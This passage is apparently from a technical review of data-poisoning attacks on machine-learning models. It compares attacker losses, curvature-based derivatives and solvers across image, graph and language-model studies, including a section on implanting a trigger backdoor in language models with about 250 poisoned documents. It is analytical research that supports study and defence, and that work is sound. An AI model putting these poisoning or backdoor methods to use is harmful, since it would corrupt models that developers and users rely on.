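The evidence for this attack is limited. Li and colleagues ran each condition only once, and some networks recovered within the five epochs. Two thousand poisons spread over all ten labels did less lasting damage than 200 with a single label. A drop of nine or ten points in accuracy is also about what one would expect if a network stopped recognising one of the ten digits. The sudden recoveries in some runs fit this explanation, but the published accuracy curves combine all the digits, so they can't show whether it is correct.

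Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who can only reorder the data, not add to it or alter it. Placing 100 selected examples at the start of training lowered accuracy after five epochs from 95.93% to 95.04%. This too was a single run, but the 0.89-point drop is not far below the 1.11-point drop that TGDA caused in a convolutional network.

### Fixed counts and fractions in language models

Language models train on so much text that even a small percentage can amount to a very large number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the percentage of poisoned documents matters. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They tried to plant a backdoor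 that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor at every model size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisons were a far smaller fraction of its data, but the extra clean text gave little protection. The researchers did not optimise the documents with gradients, so for this goal the attacker needed neither a sophisticated loss nor a hypergradient.

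The reply is that a backdoor is an easier goal than lowering accuracy on clean inputs. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to remove the backdoor response. The cancelling condition leads to the same conclusion. A model with a backdoor can fit the clean data almost as well as a clean model does, so at its parameters the clean gradient $g_c$ is close to zero and the poisons have little to offset. A model with poor general accuracy fits the clean data badly, so $g_c$ is larger, and the number of poisons needed to offset it tends to grow with the number of clean examples. A fixed number of poisoned documents can therefore be enough to create a backdoor but too few to degrade the model in general.

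Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, published in September, study general degradation. They pre-trained language models with different fractions of randomly poisoned text, using larger fractions than backdoor studies do. They compared each model with a clean one of the same size and training length, and measured the relative increase in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The increase $\Delta$ approximately followed a power law,

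$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is here the poisoned fraction of all the training data. The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time.

Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth training problem would normally give an exponent of exactly 2. Let $H$ be the Hessian of the clean training loss at the clean optimum, $G$ the Hessian of the loss used for evaluation, and $g$ the difference between the poisons' average gradient and that of the clean data. For small $\varepsilon$, the parameters move by about $-\varepsilon H^{-1}g$, and the evaluation loss rises by about

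$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\; g^{\top} H^{-1} G\, H^{-1} g .$$

The increase in evaluation loss has no term proportional to $\varepsilon$ because the clean model is at a minimum of that loss. For example, suppose a victim estimates an average from numbers with mean 10, and the attacker replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them with numbers whose mean is 20. The average moves by $10\varepsilon$, and half the squared error is $50\varepsilon^2$. Reducing the poison from 10% to 1% reduces the damage by a factor of 100.

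To explain other exponents, Halder and colleagues consider data in which rare, extreme examples carry part of the useful information. A learner that limits the influence of extreme examples loses some of this information, but raising the limit also gives the poisons more influence. If the limit changes with the poison rate to balance the two effects, the exponent can be a fraction.

They solve this exactly for a form of linear regression in which the probability of a value above $t$ falls as $t^{-q}$. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples, the exponent is $q/(q+2)$. If examples are far more plentiful than parameters, it is $2 - 2/q$. With $q = 3$, the exponents are 0.6 and about 1.33, so cutting the poison from 10% to 1% reduces the damage about 4-fold in the first case and 22-fold in the second. The amount of data relative to the size of the model therefore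 affects how much a victim gains by removing some of the poison.

The connection to real language models is less certain. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time restricts the influence of extreme directions in parameter space, much as early stopping limited movement along the flat direction in the two-parameter example. Their explanation also requires some inverse curvatures to be extremely large. They give numerical evidence for this but present the explanation as a modelling hypothesis.

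In the theory's smooth case, the exponent is 2 whatever the poisons are, but the attacker can increase the constant by choosing $g$. If training and evaluation use the same loss, $G$ equals $H$, and a gradient difference of a given size does 100 times as much damage along a direction with curvature 0.01 as along one with curvature 1.

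## Does the attacker's loss change the damage when the solver is fixed?

In Halder and colleagues' theory, the damage a poison does depends partly on the direction in which it pushes the model. The attacker's loss determines which direction an attack is optimised to push. The simplest way to measure the effect of the loss is to run the same attack twice with different losses.

### TGDA with two losses

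Lu and colleagues made this comparison on MNIST with a 3% poison budget. They had TGDA maximise either the loss on held-out clean data or the zero-sum loss, which is the victim's own training loss. The last column of the table gives their results for the min-max attack of Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, which also uses the zero-sum loss but creates its poisons one at a time. The numbers are accuracy drops in percentage points, so a negative number means accuracy rose.

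| Victim | TGDA, held-out loss | TGDA, zero-sum loss | Min-max attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.02 | 2.55 |
| Fully connected network | 1.50 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 | −0.42 | −0.42 |

In the first two columns, changing the loss removes all the damage. A drop of 0.02 points is two images in a test set of 10,000.

As in the averaging example, the zero-sum loss is higher when the poisons are hard to fit, so an attacker who maximises it can prefer a harmless set of poisons to a harmful one. Suppose the victim has 1,000 clean examples, each with a loss of 0.05 when there is no attack, and the attacker adds 30 poisons. With one set of poisons, the trained model has a loss of 10 on each poison and still 0.05 on each clean example, for a total of 350. With another set, its loss is only 0.1 on each poison but rises to 0.25 on each clean example,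 for a total of 253. An attacker who maximises the zero-sum loss chooses the first set, which does no harm, while one who maximises the loss on held-out clean data chooses the second.

Koh and colleagues' decoy constraint allows only poisons that a chosen bad model fits well, and should therefore help. In Lu and colleagues' tests, adding it to the min-max attack increased the loss of accuracy to 2.79, 0.22 and 0.06 points. The improvement is small for the two networks, probably because the decoy parameters came from training on flipped labels, which barely affect these networks.

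For both networks, the results of zero-sum TGDA are identical to those of the min-max attack, to the second decimal of the accuracy (98.07% and 99.55%). Two different attacks are unlikely to agree so exactly on two models, so Lu and colleagues may have reused the earlier min-max numbers and run TGDA with both losses only for logistic regression.

The min-max attack lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 2.55 points, while TGDA lowered it by only 0.02 points with the same zero-sum loss, so the loss alone cannot explain TGDA's failure. TGDA keeps the correct labels and makes its poisons with a generator, whereas earlier attacks usually change the labels. A mislabelled image with a high loss pulls a linear boundary the wrong way, but a correctly labelled one may even pull it in a useful direction. Maximising the poisons' loss may therefore only work for an attacker who can choose wrong labels.

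The two versions of TGDA also differ in three ways. The zero-sum version adds the poisons' own loss to the attacker's loss, uses training data instead of held-out data, and has no curvature term, because that term is zero at the victim's minimum. A third version that maximised the loss on the clean training data alone would differ from the held-out version only in its data, so comparing those two would show how much the change of data matters. The other two changes occur together, because the curvature term disappears only when the attacker's loss includes the poisons' own loss.

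Even with the held-out loss, TGDA did little damage unless the generator was first trained to reproduce clean images. When Lu and colleagues skipped this step, the drops shrank to 0.26, 0.57 and 0.41 points. For logistic regression, skipping it removed about nine-tenths of the damage, nearly as much as changing the loss did.

### High loss with few errors

The loss on held-out data is a better objective than the zero-sum loss, but it too is a surrogate. The attacker wants wrong answers, while cross-entropy measures how little probability the model gives to the right ones. Take 100 test points, and let each point that the model classifies correctly have a loss of 0.05. If the model gets ten points wrong with a loss of 12 each, the mean loss is

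$$\frac{90\times 0.05 + 10\times 12}{100} \approx 1.25 .$$

If it gets twenty points wrong with a loss of 0.8 each, the mean loss is

$$\frac{80\times 0.05 + 20\times 0.8}{100} = 0.20 .$$

The second model makes twice as many errors as the first, but the attacker's loss is six times higher for the first. With two classes, a model misclassifies a point once the loss on that point exceeds about 0.69, which is the loss when the model gives the correct class a probability of one half. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the loss on a misclassified point can keep rising, which increases the attacker's loss without causing another error.

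The gradient has the same bias. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct class of held-out point $i$, and let its margin $m_i$ be the model's score for the correct class minus its score for the other one, before it converts the scores to probabilities. The gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the parameters is then

$$\nabla_w \ell = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-p_i)\,\nabla_w m_i .$$

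Each point contributes in proportion to $1-p_i$, so the points the model already gets badly wrong get the most weight. In the first model above, each of the ten errors has a weight of almost 1, and each of the 90 correct points about 0.05. The ten errors account for about 70% of the total weight, although the attacker has nothing more to gain from them. Every attack that starts from $\nabla_w\ell$ has this bias, whether it then applies the inverse Hessian, unrolls training or matches gradients, and a more accurate hypergradient cannot correct it.

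### Margin and masked losses

The most detailed work on this problem concerns graph neural networks. These classify nodes, such as scientific papers in a citation network, using the features of each node and its neighbours. The attacker can add or remove a limited number of links and must choose which nodes to target.

In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) studied the attacker's choice of loss mainly for test-time attacks, in which the attacker changes the graph after training and the model's parameters stay fixed. On large graphs, they often saw the cross-entropy rise without a fall in accuracy. When they attacked PubMed, a citation graph with 19,717 nodes, and allowed changes to 1% of the links, the cross-entropy attack used many of those changes on nodes that the model already misclassified.

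They proposed two alternatives. Masked cross-entropy averages the ordinary loss over only the correctly classified nodes. The tanh margin subtracts the correct class's score from the highest wrong score and applies the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off in both directions. They compared these with several older losses, including the Carlini–Wagner loss, which rises as the margin shrinks and stops rising once the prediction is wrong. Another option is to lower the probability $p$ of the correct class rather than its logarithm.

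The differences are easiest to see in how hard each loss pushes a point's margin down. For two classes, differentiating each loss with respect to the margin gives these values, up to a constant factor:

| Loss | $p=0.95$ | $p=0.6$ | $p=0.4$ | $p=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
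| Probability of the correct class | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Tanh margin | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

The model misclassifies the points in the last two columns. Cross-entropy pushes hardest on the point that is already badly misclassified. The Carlini–Wagner loss does not push on misclassified points, but it pushes as hard on a very confident correct point as on one that is close to being misclassified. An attacker may therefore use the whole budget on confident points without changing any of their predictions. The other three losses concentrate on points near the boundary, where a small push can cause an error.

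Geisler and colleagues proved that this concentration is optimal in a simplified setting. They assume that the attacked nodes do not affect each other and that the number of changes needed to change a node's prediction depends only on its margin. Under these assumptions, an attacker causes the most errors by attacking nodes from easiest to hardest and moving on from each one as soon as the model misclassifies it.

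In the experiments, the benefit of changing the loss depended on the solver. With a greedy attack, which flips the links with the largest gradients, masked cross-entropy lowered accuracy at least twice as much as ordinary cross-entropy. (Geisler and colleagues report the gain as more than 200% in one passage and as a doubling in another.) With projected gradient descent, the same change made hardly any difference. This solver adjusts many possible links a little at a time and scales the changes back whenever they exceed the budget. The masked loss gives a node no weight once the model misclassifies it, so the next scaling may undo some of the changes that caused the error and make the node correct again. The attack can then go back and forth without making progress. The tanh margin avoids this because it keeps pushing a node for a short distance past the decision boundary.

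These were test-time attacks, and the argument doesn't fully apply to poisoning. In a test-time attack on a large graph, a changed link mainly affects nearby nodes, so attacking one node does little to most others. In poisoning, every test point depends on the same parameters. A parameter change that makes one wrong answer worse may also turn similar correct answers into errors, so cross-entropy's bias may waste less of the budget. Geisler and colleagues ran some poisoning tests by training new models on graphs they had already attacked, but these tests targeted single nodes and did not compare losses.

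*Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tests poisoning directly. The attacker sees the graph and the training labels but not the victim's architecture. At each step, the attacker retrains a surrogate model on the altered graph, computes the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to every possible link, and flips the link with the largest useful gradient. The victim then trains on the final graph.

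Their attack, GraD, lowers the sum of the probabilities that the model gives to its original predictions. Cross-entropy would weight each node by $1/p$, so a node with a probability of 0.1 would count four times as much as one with a probability of 0.4. GraD drops that weight. Liu and colleagues compared it with Meta-Self, a version of an earlier attack called Metattack that uses cross-entropy. With changes to 5% of the links, the victim's accuracy fell by these amounts, in percentage points:

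| Graph | Clean accuracy | Meta-Self | GraD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.7% | 5.9 | 10.3 |
| Cora-ML | 84.0% | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Citeseer | 69.9% | 9.5 | 14.1 |
| Polblogs | 95.4% | 19.6 | 25.9 |

The first three graphs contain scientific papers and the fourth contains political blogs. The figures are averages over ten runs, with spreads of at most 0.9 points. The victims in the table were the same general type of network as the surrogate. Against two other types of network, GraD did more damage than Meta-Self in seven of eight cases, though by only 0.2 points in one of the seven.

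The predictions on the altered graphs also fit the explanation. After Meta-Self, many nodes had very high or very low confidence, as one would expect if the attack had concentrated on nodes it had already flipped and left others alone. After GraD, fewer nodes were at both extremes.

However, the two attacks also differ in how they compute the gradient. Meta-Self differentiates through the surrogate's training, while GraD retrains the surrogate and then takes an ordinary gradient with the surrogate's parameters fixed. GraD did more damage even though its gradient ignores how the attack changes the trained parameters. Either its better loss more than made up for the simpler gradient, or the simpler gradient was itself an advantage. Running Meta-Self with GraD's loss would show which explanation is right.

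MetaPoison, the targeted attack that unrolls training, also uses a margin loss of the Carlini–Wagner type, but the case for replacing cross-entropy is weaker there. Geisler and colleagues note that maximising cross-entropy is often sufficient to change the prediction for a single image or node, since the attacker doesn't have to divide a budget among many targets. A margin loss still has a practical advantage when the attacker trains several surrogate models at once, because further progress on models that already give the wanted answer can stop improving the loss.

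### When the attacker can change every training image

An attacker who can alter the whole training set can succeed with losses that are nearly useless to one who can only add data. Two such attacks have opposite objectives. Error-minimising noise, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2021, alters the images so that the model finds them as easy as possible to fit:

$$\min_w\ \min_\delta\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i,\,w) .$$

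Here $\delta_i$ is the noise on image $x_i$, which has the label $y_i$. Error-maximising noise makes the images as hard as possible for a model with fixed parameters $w_c$, which the attacker has trained on clean data:

$$\max_\delta\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i,\,w_c) .$$

Solving this second problem is the usual way to create adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a trained model. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) used these examples as training data with their original labels.

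A new ResNet-18 reached 94.56% accuracy when trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. When noise changed every training image by at most 8 of 255 levels per pixel, accuracy fell to 19.85% with error-minimising noise and to 6.25% with error-maximising noise, which is below the 10% expected from guessing. Random noise with the same limit left accuracy at 90.52%.

Opposite objectives can have the same effect because both change what the model learns to associate with a label. With error-minimising noise, the model learns the added pattern instead of the picture, so it does badly on clean test images, which lack the pattern. Error-maximising noise adds real but misleading features. If the attacker changes a picture of a dog until the clean model classifies it as a cat, the picture contains features that networks use to recognise cats, but its label is still "dog". A model trained on many such pictures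 learns to associate those features with "dog" and classifies clean pictures of cats as dogs.

Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each altered image the label that the clean model assigned to it. Training on the same images with these nominally incorrect labels raised ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 6.25% to 75.69%. The altered images therefore still contained much useful information, which the original labels had attached to the wrong classes.

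The noise is "error-maximising" only for the clean model used to craft it. After training on the altered images, the victim classified 99.99% of them correctly, so its loss must have been low on nearly all of them. In a zero-sum game, the attacker would therefore have lost. But the victim classified only 6.16% of the original, unaltered training images correctly. The attacker's loss at fixed parameters did not predict its value after retraining. The attack worked because of the features that raising this loss had introduced into the images.

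Fowl and colleagues also changed the loss while keeping the solver, which makes for a cleaner test than the one with TGDA. Instead of raising the loss for the correct label, a second version lowers the loss for one particular wrong class, which is the same for every image in a given original class. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy after training on each version:

| Data and limit per pixel | Any wrong class | One chosen wrong class |
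|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 levels | 40.14% | 23.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 6.25% | 7.25% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | 45.07% | 3.57% |
| ImageNet, 8 levels | 36.63% | 1.45% |

Choosing a class made little difference on CIFAR-10 with the higher limit, where both versions destroyed the model. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the attack without a chosen class damaged the model, while the attack with one made it useless. Fowl and colleagues suggest that without a chosen class the attack pushes most images towards a few classes, so the added features don't distinguish one label from another and the victim model doesn't use them. With a chosen class, every label gets its own misleading features.

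Even the zero-sum loss works when the attacker can alter every training image. Lu and colleagues used TGDA with this loss to alter all of CIFAR-10's training images, and ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 16.65%, compared with 19.93% for error-minimising noise. They did not limit the size of TGDA's changes, so the comparison favours TGDA. The zero-sum loss is weak when the attacker can only add data, because the loss on the clean training images can stay low while the added ones become harder to fit. That could not happen here because no clean training images remained.

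The advantage disappears once some clean data remains. Fowl and colleagues compared training on the clean part of CIFAR-10 alone with training on the clean part plus the images altered by error-maximising noise:

| Share of the data left clean | Clean images only | Clean and altered images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% |

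The altered images hardly changed the victim's accuracy, except with 10% clean data, where they raised it by three points. Accuracy fell mainly because the victim had fewer clean images. An attacker who can only add data doesn't remove any clean images, so this kind of noise should do almost no damage.

Clean images limit the damage only if they belong to the class under attack. In a face-recognition experiment, Fowl and colleagues altered only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect. The model's accuracy on those people still fell from 86% to 8%, and to 16% with error-minimising noise. The dataset contained no clean photographs of them for the model to learn from.

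Error-minimising noise has little effect when all the clean images remain. Lu and colleagues measured a drop of 0.19 points for ResNet-18 with a 3% budget, about the same as the drop from flipped labels (0.16), while TGDA's was 5.54. The attacks also use different solvers, and TGDA took 162 hours against 8.4 for error-minimising noise, but a better solver would not make the noise effective. Images that perfectly solved its objective would have a loss near zero and therefore almost no training gradient, so they could not offset the gradient of the clean data or hold the model at bad parameters. TGDA's loss, by contrast, rises only if the poisons have an effect despite the clean data.

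### Losses that contain curvature

An attacker can also put curvature into the loss itself. The sharpness-aware attack of He, Xu and colleagues (2023) replaces a targeted attacker's loss at the trained parameters with the worst value within a distance $\rho$:

$$\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\ \ell(w_*+v)\ \approx\ \ell(w_*) + \rho\,\|\nabla_w\ell\| + \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,u^{\top}\,\nabla_{ww}\ell\;u ,$$

where $u$ is the direction in which the attacker's loss rises fastest. A targeted attacker wants a low loss, so the two extra terms penalise poisons whose effect would disappear after a small change in the parameters.

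Suppose one set of poisons gives the attacker a loss of 0.1 on the surrogate model but 2.0 on the worst model within a distance $\rho$ of it, while another set gives 0.3 and 0.5. An attacker minimising the ordinary loss would choose the first set, and one minimising the sharpness-aware loss would choose the second. The second is safer if the victim's training ends close to the surrogate's parameters but not exactly at them. If a new random start takes the victim much further away than $\rho$, a low sharpness-aware loss doesn't guarantee that the poisons will work.

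The change affects only the loss, so an attacker can combine it with an existing solver, and He, Xu and colleagues report that it strengthens several types of attack. In *Deferred Poisoning*, He, Tian and colleagues tested a sharpness-aware backdoor and four others against VGG16, an image network, on CIFAR-10. The sharpness-aware backdoor succeeded 77% of the time, while the others ranged from 58% to 95%. It also left the model with 87% accuracy on clean images, the highest of the five. The attacks differ in much more than their losses, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of sharpness, but it does show that a sharpness-aware loss doesn't guarantee the strongest attack.

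The main subject of *Deferred Poisoning* is a different use of curvature. The attack aims to produce a model that passes ordinary tests but fails when its inputs change slightly, whether because someone attacks it or because of natural noise. The attacker alters every training image by a small amount $\delta$ and looks for noise and parameters that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x,w) + \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,w) - \|H_x\|_F^2 .$$

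The first two terms keep the loss low on clean and altered images. The third rewards curvature. $H_x$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the pixels of the altered image, not the parameters, and $\|H_x\|_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries.

High curvature of the loss with respect to the pixels makes a model fragile because the loss rises quickly around each image. If an image is at a low point of the loss, a change of size $s$ along a direction with curvature $h$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 h s^2$. With $s = 0.1$, a curvature of 2 raises the loss by 0.01, and a curvature of 200 raises it by 1. The loss on the unchanged image is the same in both cases, so accuracy on unchanged images doesn't measure this fragility.

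The attacker alternates between training the model on clean and altered images and updating the noise with the model fixed. Computing the Hessian $H_x$ took about eight seconds per CIFAR-10 image, so He and colleagues replaced it with the product of the Hessian and a vector of length 1, which takes about 0.008 seconds. The product's length never exceeds $\|H_x\|_F$, so increasing it raises a lower bound on the curvature. The attack never computes a hypergradient. The method does not guarantee that a new victim will have high curvature around clean images, and the evidence for it is experimental.

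With changes of at most 3 levels per pixel, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Victim | Clean training | Clean training, noisy test images | Poisoned training | Poisoned training, noisy test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 89% | 80% | 75% | 45% |
| ResNet-18 | 81% | 60% | 76% | 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 78% | 63% | 73% | 37% |

Gaussian noise on the test images lowered the clean models' accuracy by 9 to 21 points and the poisoned models' accuracy by 30 to 36 points. The attacker had crafted the poisons on VGG16, so this sensitivity to noise carried over to other architectures.

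He and colleagues describe clean and poisoned models as almost equally accurate. That is true on TinyImageNet, where none of the three networks they tested lost more than one percentage point. But accuracy fell by 5 to 14 points on CIFAR-10 and by 4 to 7 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. A victim who knew what accuracy to expect would probably notice a drop from 89% to 75%. On TinyImageNet, though, ResNet-18 kept its accuracy of 72%, while the smallest change the DeepFool attack needed to fool it fell from 0.28% to 0.09% of the image's size.

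The closest thing to a test of the curvature term is a comparison of Deferred Poisoning with error-minimising noise, which also alternates between training and noise updates but has no such term. With the same limit of 3 levels, VGG16 trained on error-minimising noise had 87% accuracy, and 62% when an attacker changed each test image by at most one level, close to the clean model's 89% and 65%. With Deferred Poisoning, the figures were 75% and 14%. The two attacks also differ in whether the surrogate trains on clean images, but that difference is unlikely to make a model more fragile, so the curvature term is the more likely cause of the fragility.

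The effect reversed when the victim penalised the same curvature in the pixels during training. The change that DeepFool needed to fool a poisoned ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.39% to 1.54% of the image's size, above the clean model's 1.24%, but the victim's accuracy fell from 76% to 71%.

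## Does curvature information make stronger poisons when the loss is fixed?

To measure what curvature adds, an experiment must keep the attacker's loss the same and change only how the attacker differentiates it. The main comparisons between TGDA and earlier attacks also change several other things, so on their own they don't isolate the effect of curvature.

### TGDA against earlier attacks

Lu and colleagues attacked three MNIST models with a 3% poison budget. The table shows the accuracy drop in percentage points and, in brackets, the hours each attack took to craft the poisons. The improved min-max attack is the zero-sum attack with Koh and colleagues' decoy constraint.

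| Victim | Back-gradient | Improved min-max | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.53 (27) | 2.79 (19) | 2.79 (1.1) |
| Fully connected network | 0.37 (239) | 0.22 (73) | 1.50 (15) |
| Convolutional network | 0.09 (2,153) | 0.06 (246) | 1.11 (75) |

TGDA did more damage than the back-gradient attack in every comparison and was 16 to 29 times faster. Against the convolutional network, the back-gradient attack ran for about 90 days and caused nine extra errors on 10,000 test images, while TGDA caused 111 in about three days.

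The advantage is smallest for logistic regression, where TGDA beats the back-gradient attack by 0.26 points and ties with the improved min-max attack. This fits poorly with the view that curvature makes poisons strong, because logistic regression has a convex loss, so implicit differentiation should be most accurate there, and the min-max attack doesn't use the inverse Hessian. Gradient cancelling later lowered the model's accuracy by 11 points with the same budget and valid pixel values, so a limit on the possible damage doesn't explain the tie.

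On CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues compared TGDA with MetaPoison, again with a 3% budget. TGDA lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network by 4.29 points and that of ResNet-18 by 5.54, compared with 1.13 and 2.05 for MetaPoison. The spread over three runs was at most 0.12 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. TGDA took 42 hours for the convolutional network and 162 for ResNet-18, while MetaPoison took 35 and 108. TGDA ran on eight GPUs in parallel, so the hours may understate the difference in computation.

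### What differs besides the derivative

The back-gradient attack unrolls training, so it already uses curvature. It makes its poisons one at a time and gives them wrong labels, while TGDA makes them together and keeps the correct labels. Wrong labels may be a poor starting point against neural networks, since flipping labels without any optimisation lowered accuracy by only 0.05 points for the fully connected network and 0.01 for the convolutional network, compared with 1.52 for logistic regression.

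Results for pGAN, another attack that Lu and colleagues tested, suggest that the way poisons are produced matters a lot. Like TGDA, pGAN generates them with a neural network. Without any defence, it lowered accuracy by 2.52 points for logistic regression, 1.09 for the fully connected network and 0.74 for the convolutional network. For both networks, the drop was about 64% of the way from the back-gradient attack's to TGDA's. pGAN differs from both attacks in other ways, including a constraint that keeps its poisons similar to clean data, so this figure does not isolate the generator's effect. Still, the result makes it hard to credit most of TGDA's advantage to the inverse Hessian.

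The size of the problem also puts the back-gradient attack at a disadvantage. Muñoz-González and colleagues had shown it working with 1,000 MNIST training images, while Lu and colleagues used the full dataset, with part of it set aside for validation. If the number of poisons was 3% of the remaining 42,000 images, or 1,260, the attack spent about 1.7 hours on each poison for the convolutional network. TGDA's running time doesn't depend on the number of poisons.

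MetaPoison is a closer match to TGDA, because Lu and colleagues ran both within the same framework. It unrolls only two training steps, which in the earlier two-parameter example gave almost the same direction as ignoring curvature, so it may use much less curvature information than TGDA. That difference may not explain the CIFAR-10 results on its own, because MetaPoison also averages over 24 models and updates the poisons only 60 times, while TGDA trains its generator for 200 epochs. Lu and colleagues attribute MetaPoison's weakness to its having been designed for targeted attacks.

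### Changing how often each side updates

More can be learned from experiments that keep TGDA's loss, its generator and its formula for the hypergradient, and change only the schedule. In each round, the attacker updates the generator $m$ times and the simulated victim takes $n$ training steps. Lu and colleagues tried five combinations on two MNIST models. They report that $m=20$, $n=1$ takes ten times as much computation as the default, $m=1$, $n=20$. If $a$ is the computation for one attacker update and $b$ that for one training step, then

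$$20a + b = 10\,(a + 20b), \qquad\text{so}\qquad a \approx 20b .$$

One update with the inverse Hessian takes about as much computation as 20 training steps. The last column of the table shows the computation per round relative to the default, estimated from this ratio.

| Attacker updates | Victim steps | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
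| 1 | 1 | 2.38 | 1.01 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.06 | 1.71 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.57 | 1.19 | 10.5 |

TGDA's advantage over the back-gradient attack on the fully connected network does not depend on training its simulated victim for longer. In the row with one update and one step per round, TGDA still lowered that network's accuracy by 1.01 points, compared with 0.37 for the back-gradient attack. On logistic regression, TGDA did slightly worse, lowering accuracy by 2.38 points compared with 2.53.

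In the first row the attack almost completely fails, even though the attacker computes the inverse Hessian. The simulated victim stays at the parameters it learned from clean data, which are close to a minimum of the loss on held-out clean data. The attacker's gradient with respect to the parameters is therefore small, and multiplying it by an accurate inverse Hessian doesn't make it informative. In the averaging example, the attacker's loss is $\tfrac12(w-10)^2$ and the clean average is 10. The slope there is $(10-10)\times 0.1 = 0$, so an attacker who always computes it at the clean average never moves the poison. Once the average has moved to 11, the slope is 0.1 and the attack can proceed.

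This problem doesn't arise for a targeted attack. A clean model usually classifies the target image correctly, so the loss for the wrong label is high and has a large gradient from the start. That is one reason *Witches' Brew* can craft its poisons on a frozen model.

The bottom two rows are harder to explain. When the generator makes 20 updates for every training step, the simulated victim should be further from a minimum, which should make the implicit differentiation formula less accurate. Yet this version did the most damage to both models. Lu and colleagues attribute its success to solving the attacker's maximisation problem better. But with 20 updates and 20 steps, the attacker makes just as many updates against a better-trained victim, and the damage is less than in the default version. These differences are well above the spread of 0.07 and 0.02 points over three default runs. Neither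 the accuracy of the derivative nor the number of updates explains the whole pattern.

For the fully connected network, the damage ranges from 1.01 to 1.71 points across the four schedules that train the victim at all, even though all four use the same loss and formula. A half-point difference between two attacks with different derivatives could therefore come from their schedules alone.

### Where the attacker evaluates the derivative

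By default, the simulated victim keeps its parameters from round to round, which is called a warm start. Lu and colleagues also tried a cold start, which resets the victim to the clean model's parameters before each round of training. The cold-started victim has less time to adapt to the current poisons, so the attacker computes the hypergradient at parameters closer to the clean model's.

Switching from the warm start to the cold start reduced the damage from 2.79 to 2.51 points for logistic regression (10%), from 1.50 to 1.27 for the fully connected network (15%) and from 1.11 to 0.80 for the convolutional network (28%). The published table gives a drop of 2.41 points for logistic regression with the cold start, but the accuracies beside it imply 2.51. Computing the derivative at parameters the poisoned victim is likely to have therefore helps, though the benefit is modest once the victim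 has trained for 20 steps.

Reversing the order of play had a larger effect on the two networks, though not on logistic regression. In the standard formulation, the attacker moves first and anticipates how the victim will train. When Lu and colleagues let the victim move first, the drops shrank by 8%, 29% and 58%, to 2.56, 1.06 and 0.47 points. This is consistent with a benefit from anticipating the victim's response, especially against the convolutional network. But the reversal also changes the role of the simulated victim, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's derivative.

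### Attacks without the inverse Hessian

A direct test would run TGDA once as published and once with a constant in place of the inverse Hessian. The second version would move the poisons in the same direction as gradient matching would, but would still retrain the simulated victim between updates. None of the ablations above makes this substitution.

Gradient matching allows an indirect comparison. Lu and colleagues included it when they tested gradient cancelling in 2023, and gradient matching did more damage than TGDA to all five victims. So an attack that treats curvature as equal in all directions can evidently do at least as well as one that computes the inverse Hessian.

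However, the losses differ. In the version outlined in 2022, the poisons imitate the gradient of a reversed cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gets clean examples wrong. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, ordinary cross-entropy is $-\log p$, and the usual reversed form is $-\log(1-p)$. With two classes, the gradient with respect to an example's margin has size $1-p$ for ordinary cross-entropy and $p$ for the reversed form. For an example that the clean model classifies with $p = 0.95$, these sizes are 0.05 and 0.95.

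The reversed loss therefore has a large gradient at the clean parameters, where the ordinary held-out loss has almost none, so the attacker can work with a frozen model. TGDA could not do this when its victim took no training steps. Part of gradient matching's success may come from this change of loss, and the comparison cannot show how TGDA would have performed with the same loss and no inverse Hessian.

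For targeted attacks, *Witches' Brew* was more successful and far faster than MetaPoison. Gradient matching is clearly the better choice when computation is limited, but its higher success rate can't be attributed to the derivative alone, since the attacks also use different losses and different numbers of surrogate models. The evidence from graphs has the same weakness, because GraD beat Metattack's Meta-Self version with a simpler derivative but also a better loss.

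### How much computation the Hessian takes

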